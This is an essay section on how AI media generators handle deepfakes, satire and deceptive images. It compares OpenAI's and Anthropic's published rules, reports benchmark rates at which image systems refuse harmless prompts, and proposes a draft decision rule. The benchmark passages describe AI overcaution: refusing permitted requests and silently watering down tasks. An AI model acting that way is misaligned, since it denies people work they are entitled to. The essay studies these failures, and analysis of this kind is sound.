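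Unlike a court or a platform, a model can still change the content. It can put a notice inside the picture, exaggerate the voice, draw the mayor as a cartoon or offer the joke as text. It can also ask the user a question, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public behaviour rules, bars models from asking about intent "for the purpose of determining whether to refuse or comply". That makes sense for satire, because a forger can also claim to be making a parody. Asking where in the frame the notice should go is more useful, because the answer helps even if the user is lying about their intent.

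The model is seldom the only safeguard. For Sora 2, the model behind its video app, OpenAI also used software to scan video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts, and set stricter thresholds for videos in the app's social feed. But those filters could not track where a video went after it was downloaded either.

### What the published rules cover

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long behaviour rules. The table gives the parts closest to deceptive media.

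| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | No general rule on deceptive images of real people; no help with copying a doctor's signature, even to speed up an insurance claim | Strict honesty, but only about what Claude itself sincerely asserts; helping users deceive others depends on the likely harm |
| Impersonation | Synthetic speech only in a preset voice | No help with defamatory claims about real people; no hurtful imitation of controversial figures that would embarrass Anthropic |
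| Political content | Persuasion for a broad audience is allowed; manipulating particular people or demographic groups is not | Large-scale disinformation is listed among illegitimate ways to manipulate elections |
| Creative work | Erotica and gore only where the context, such as art or news, makes them appropriate | Weigh the value of the work against the chance that somebody is using it "as a shield" |

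A voice assistant that followed OpenAI's Model Spec could read out Christopher Kohls's script but not imitate Harris. The rule on political content would not stop a forged confession meant for the whole electorate, because the rule depends on whom the content targets, not on whether it is true. OpenAI says misuse such as scams is hard to address through the model's behaviour because it concerns "how content is used after it is generated". The company leaves much of that work to its usage policies and the systems around the model.

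Under the constitution, Claude does not lie by writing a parody speech, since both Claude and the user know that the words don't express Claude's own views. Whether Claude should write one that could pass for a leaked transcript depends on factors such as how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether it is reversible and whether anyone consented. The constitution also has hard constraints that no user can override. The constraint on child sexual abuse material plainly covers some deepfakes, but no hard constraint covers deepfakes in general, so nearly all the cases in earlier sections would be left to Claude's judgement.

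### How often image generators get it wrong

Both companies say their models do not always behave as these documents intend. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how often five image-generation systems refused harmless prompts and complied with harmful ones. They used 1,800 harmless prompts that looked risky, spread evenly over nine categories such as violence and privacy, and 1,785 harmful counterparts. They counted a harmful prompt as a failure if the system produced an image that at least two of three AI models judged harmful.

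| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that produced a harmful image | Harmless prompts about individuals' privacy refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, for developers | 18.5% | 32.6% | 7.5% |
| DALL-E 3, on the ChatGPT website | 51.7% | 17.5% | 88.0% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 42.5% | 36.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 37.8% | 14.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 80.5% | 0.0% |

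These refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would have seen, because the researchers chose prompts that another model tended to refuse. Comparisons between the systems are more informative. The two versions of DALL-E 3 used the same image model, yet one refused harmless privacy prompts almost twelve times as often as the other. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had set stricter filters for the public website. In general, the systems that prevented more harmful images also refused more harmless requests.

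Some of the errors did not improve safety. On prompts about illegal activities, two systems refused more of the harmless versions than the harmful ones. In one pair, a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes was refused, but a realistic picture of smugglers planning their routes in a warehouse was not.

Those systems are now old, and newer ones still differ widely. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. The refused prompts included neutral ones, such as a request to show Bangladesh's social environment toward women. Some of the other refusals may have been justified, so 21.2% is not a rate of wrongful refusal. Counting refusals can also take guesswork. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*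 (2026), whose prompts included real celebrities, had to treat an "unknown" error from an earlier Nano Banana model as a refusal, because the system had no separate code for filtered content.

Companies' own tests can leave out wrongful refusals. In its September 2026 safety report on ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI says it tested its safeguards with prompts written to produce forbidden images and counted how many unsafe images the system blocked or showed. A test with no harmless prompts cannot measure how often the safeguards would block harmless requests. The three research benchmarks also have no category for political satire, so they don't measure how often image generators refuse it.

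### A draft rule in five questions

The earlier cases suggest a series of questions that a model could apply with limited information. Their order matters because the early ones let most requests through quickly.

1. **Does the content show a real person or event, or something people could take for one?** If not, the model can make it, subject to its other rules. Dragons and cartoon cities need no further thought. The second half of the question brings in invented events in real places, such as the destruction of Haifa.

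2. **Would a foreseeable viewer take it for a record once the caption is gone?** The model should judge the file alone because it has no control over the caption, and the Harris parody lost its label on the day Kohls posted it. A few credulous viewers should not be enough. If the answer is no, the model can skip to the fourth question.

3. **What harm follows if people believe it?** A fake dog ban leads to angry phone calls, while a fake polling date costs people their votes. The model should consider how serious the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether a correction could reach them in time. It can do this without guessing the user's motive.

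4. **Does the harm exist even if nobody believes it?** This covers sexualised images, degrading pictures of private people and clones that take a performer's work. A notice doesn't help here, so the model needs a good reason to think that the person shown has agreed. Politicians have to tolerate more ridicule than private people do, but not sexual images.

5. **What is the mildest response that removes the harm?** The model can make the content as asked, add a notice inside it, make the satire plainer, choose a less realistic style, offer another format or refuse. A refusal costs harmless users everything they asked for, so it comes last. But a notice is too weak for serious harms because, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues found, AI labels only slightly reduce belief in false claims.

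A model that changes a request also has to tell the user what it changed. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, lists giving "a watered-down version of the task without telling the user why" among the signs of excessive caution that Claude should avoid. Changes the user isn't told about can easily spoil the result. A satirist, for example, may prefer no video to one that makes a different joke. When Cheng and colleagues had an AI model reword harmless prompts about illegal activities, refusals on the ChatGPT website fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

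The user's stated purpose has a limited role in this rule. An admitted wish to fool voters is a reason for the model to refuse, but a claim of satire should carry very little weight in the decision to help, though it can help the model choose a style that suits the joke. Anthropic gives such claims more weight, partly because a user who lies to get help takes on some of the responsibility for the result. It is fair to blame the user for lying, but that does not protect the person in the picture.

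### Ten borderline requests

Two simpler rules are worth comparing with the draft. The first is to refuse realistic depictions of real people. The second is to allow anything the user labels as satire and apply the first rule to everything else. The "best response" column gives a judgement about each case, based on facts that the model might not have.

| Request | Best response | Refuse realistic depictions of real people | Allow anything labelled satire | Draft rule |
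|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a rubbish bin from a family photograph | Make it | Refuse (error) | Refuse (error) | Make it |
| A parody campaign advertisement in a clone of the candidate's voice | Make it with an obviously exaggerated voice | Refuse (error) | Make it as asked (error) | Exaggerate the voice |
| A deadpan picture of a president endorsing a rival party's governor, for a satirical site's own readers | Make it as asked | Refuse (error) | Make it as asked | Add a notice that weakens the joke (error) |
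| A senator grinning as he repeats a real quotation, for an attack advertisement | Offer the quotation over a drawing | Refuse (error) | Refuse (error) | Offer the quotation over a drawing |
| A real arrest photograph, altered to make a calm woman sob, "as a meme" | Refuse | Refuse | Make it (error) | Refuse |
| An obviously fake nude of a colleague, "as a joke" | Refuse | Make it (error) | Make it (error) | Refuse |
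| A real city in ruins with a "live" banner, for a news page | Refuse | Make it (error) | Make it (error) | Refuse |
| A 1962 cabinet meeting recreated from the minutes, for a documentary | Make it with a notice in the picture | Refuse (error) | Refuse (error) | Make it with a notice in the picture |
| Remove a man from the edge of a minister's photograph, "to tidy it up"; he is a lobbyist she denies meeting | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Make it (error) |
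| Martin Luther King making monkey noises, "as satire" | Refuse | Refuse | Make it (error) | Refuse |
| **Harmless requests refused or spoiled** | | **5** | **3** | **1** |
| **Harmful requests granted** | | **2** | **5** | **1** |

A rule that refuses every realistic depiction of a real person blocks half the requests for no good reason. It also allows two harmful ones, the ruined city because it contains no people and the fake nude because it is not realistic. Making an exception whenever the user claims satire allows only one of the wrongly blocked requests, the deadpan endorsement, and lets through the altered arrest photograph because the user called it a meme.

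The draft rule makes two errors because the model lacks information about how its output will be used and by whom. Nothing in its input shows that the endorsement will appear where readers expect jokes, so it adds a notice they don't need. It also cannot identify the lobbyist, and asking users who they are would not help, because a dishonest user would say he was a tourist. Provenance metadata could at least record that somebody had removed a person, which might help a journalist who obtained the original file.

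This test is biased toward the draft, because the draft's questions and the test requests came from the same cases. It also assumes that a model would answer each question correctly, which the measured errors give little reason to expect. Some of the responses chosen as best are also disputable. Someone who thinks crude satire of historical figures should be allowed would count the King refusal as a mistake, which would give the draft three errors, the first simple rule eight and the second seven. A fairer test would use requests someone else collected and have several people independently choose the best response to each.

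### A 1% refusal rate across a million requests

An error rate that sounds low can still affect a lot of people. Suppose, for illustration, that a model receives a million requests, refuses 1% of the harmless ones and stops 90% of the misuse.

| Share of requests that are misuse | Harmless requests refused | Misuses stopped | Wrongful refusals per misuse stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.9 | About 11,000 |
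| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 90 | 111 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,990 | 900 | 11 |
| 1 in 15 | 9,333 | 60,000 | 0.16 |

The last column shows how much worse a typical misuse has to be than a wrongful refusal for the policy to do more good than harm. At 1 in 10,000, stopping a sexual image of a colleague is probably worth 111 wrongful refusals because such images do so much harm, but stopping a fake dog ban almost certainly isn't. Anthropic reasons similarly when it tells Claude to decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could misuse them, and to help with others even if most users mean ill, because little harm could result.

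Misuse is not always rare. If nine in ten of the sexualised images Grok made in early January 2026 were harmless, roughly 1 in 15 of all the pictures it made then were harmful. At that rate, even a crude filter does far more good than harm. A company needs to estimate misuse separately for each feature, because a tool for editing real photographs may attract much more of it than one for drawing cartoons.

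Milder responses can be easier to justify than refusals. At the rate of 1 in 10,000, suppose the model adds a notice to the 9,999 doubtful requests instead of refusing them. If an unnecessary notice is a tenth as bad as a wrongful refusal, and notices prevent only 50 misuses instead of 90, a misuse has to be about 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal to justify the policy, compared with 111 times for refusing. Refusing prevents 40 more misuses, so it remains the better response to the worst harms.

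An average error rate also doesn't show whose requests are wrongly refused. Most wrongful refusals involve requests that resemble misuse, and realistic satire resembles it closely. If satire of real people made up 2% of the million requests and accounted for all the wrongful refusals, the model would refuse half of that satire with an overall error rate of 1%.

### Fixed rules or judgement

The draft rule leaves a lot to the model's judgement, particularly in its second and third questions. A company could write a stricter rule, such as "never clone a candidate's voice". Users could predict the result, outsiders could easily check it, and the rule would be hard to get around by arguing because the user's explanation would make no difference.

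OpenAI favours explicit rules partly because a model has so little information about each situation. Specific guidance replaces many separate judgement calls and makes answers to similar requests more consistent. The company also argues that even a very intelligent model would need rules, because intelligence does not settle how to trade one value against another. Even if a model could predict exactly how many people a parody would amuse and how many it would fool, somebody would still have to decide how much each group should count. Publishing the rule at least lets people see that decision and object to it.

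Askell and Carlsmith accept that clear rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, but they generally prefer judgement because rules fail in unforeseen situations. They also argue that a model trained to follow a narrow rule even where it makes no sense may learn something broader and worse, such as that it should protect itself before helping anyone. If so, a model trained to refuse every picture of a politician might become more evasive about politics in general. They present this as their current understanding, and the constitution gives no experimental results to support it.

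The two companies' approaches are closer than this suggests. OpenAI's document contains many defaults that users can change and guidance for weighing difficult cases, and Anthropic's contains hard constraints. Law professor Yuval Shany finds that many parts of Anthropic's constitution are broad principles without clear-cut rules, but that it still provides concrete tools for shaping Claude's decisions, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. If Claude refused a satirist's request, the satirist would still find it hard to identify which sentence of the constitution Claude had misapplied.

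Askell and Carlsmith think rules work best where mistakes are severe, where judgement may be unreliable or where flexibility would invite manipulation. Sexual images of real people fit that description well, because the harm is serious, the model cannot verify consent, and users will invent excuses. A fixed ban on realistic fakes would also suit false instructions about when or how to vote, because few legitimate projects need a convincing fake. Some film-makers would be unable to generate a useful scene, but they could shoot it with an actor.

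Judgement works better than fixed rules for satire, retouching and historical reconstruction, because small details change the right answer. OpenAI's block on videos of Martin Luther King Jr., for example, also ruled out respectful ones. A filter that used a word list to catch forged speeches would also catch most political comedy.

Relying on a model's judgement is especially risky in politics, because the model might rate jokes about one party as funnier or more believable than jokes about another. It would then favour one side even though no rule required it, which is close to what Mendez objected to in California's law. A company can test for this by sending the same requests with the politicians' names and parties swapped, and comparing how often the model refuses or adds a notice. It could also publish worked examples beside the rule, much as courts build up case law, so that satirists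 could see how the model should treat requests like theirs.
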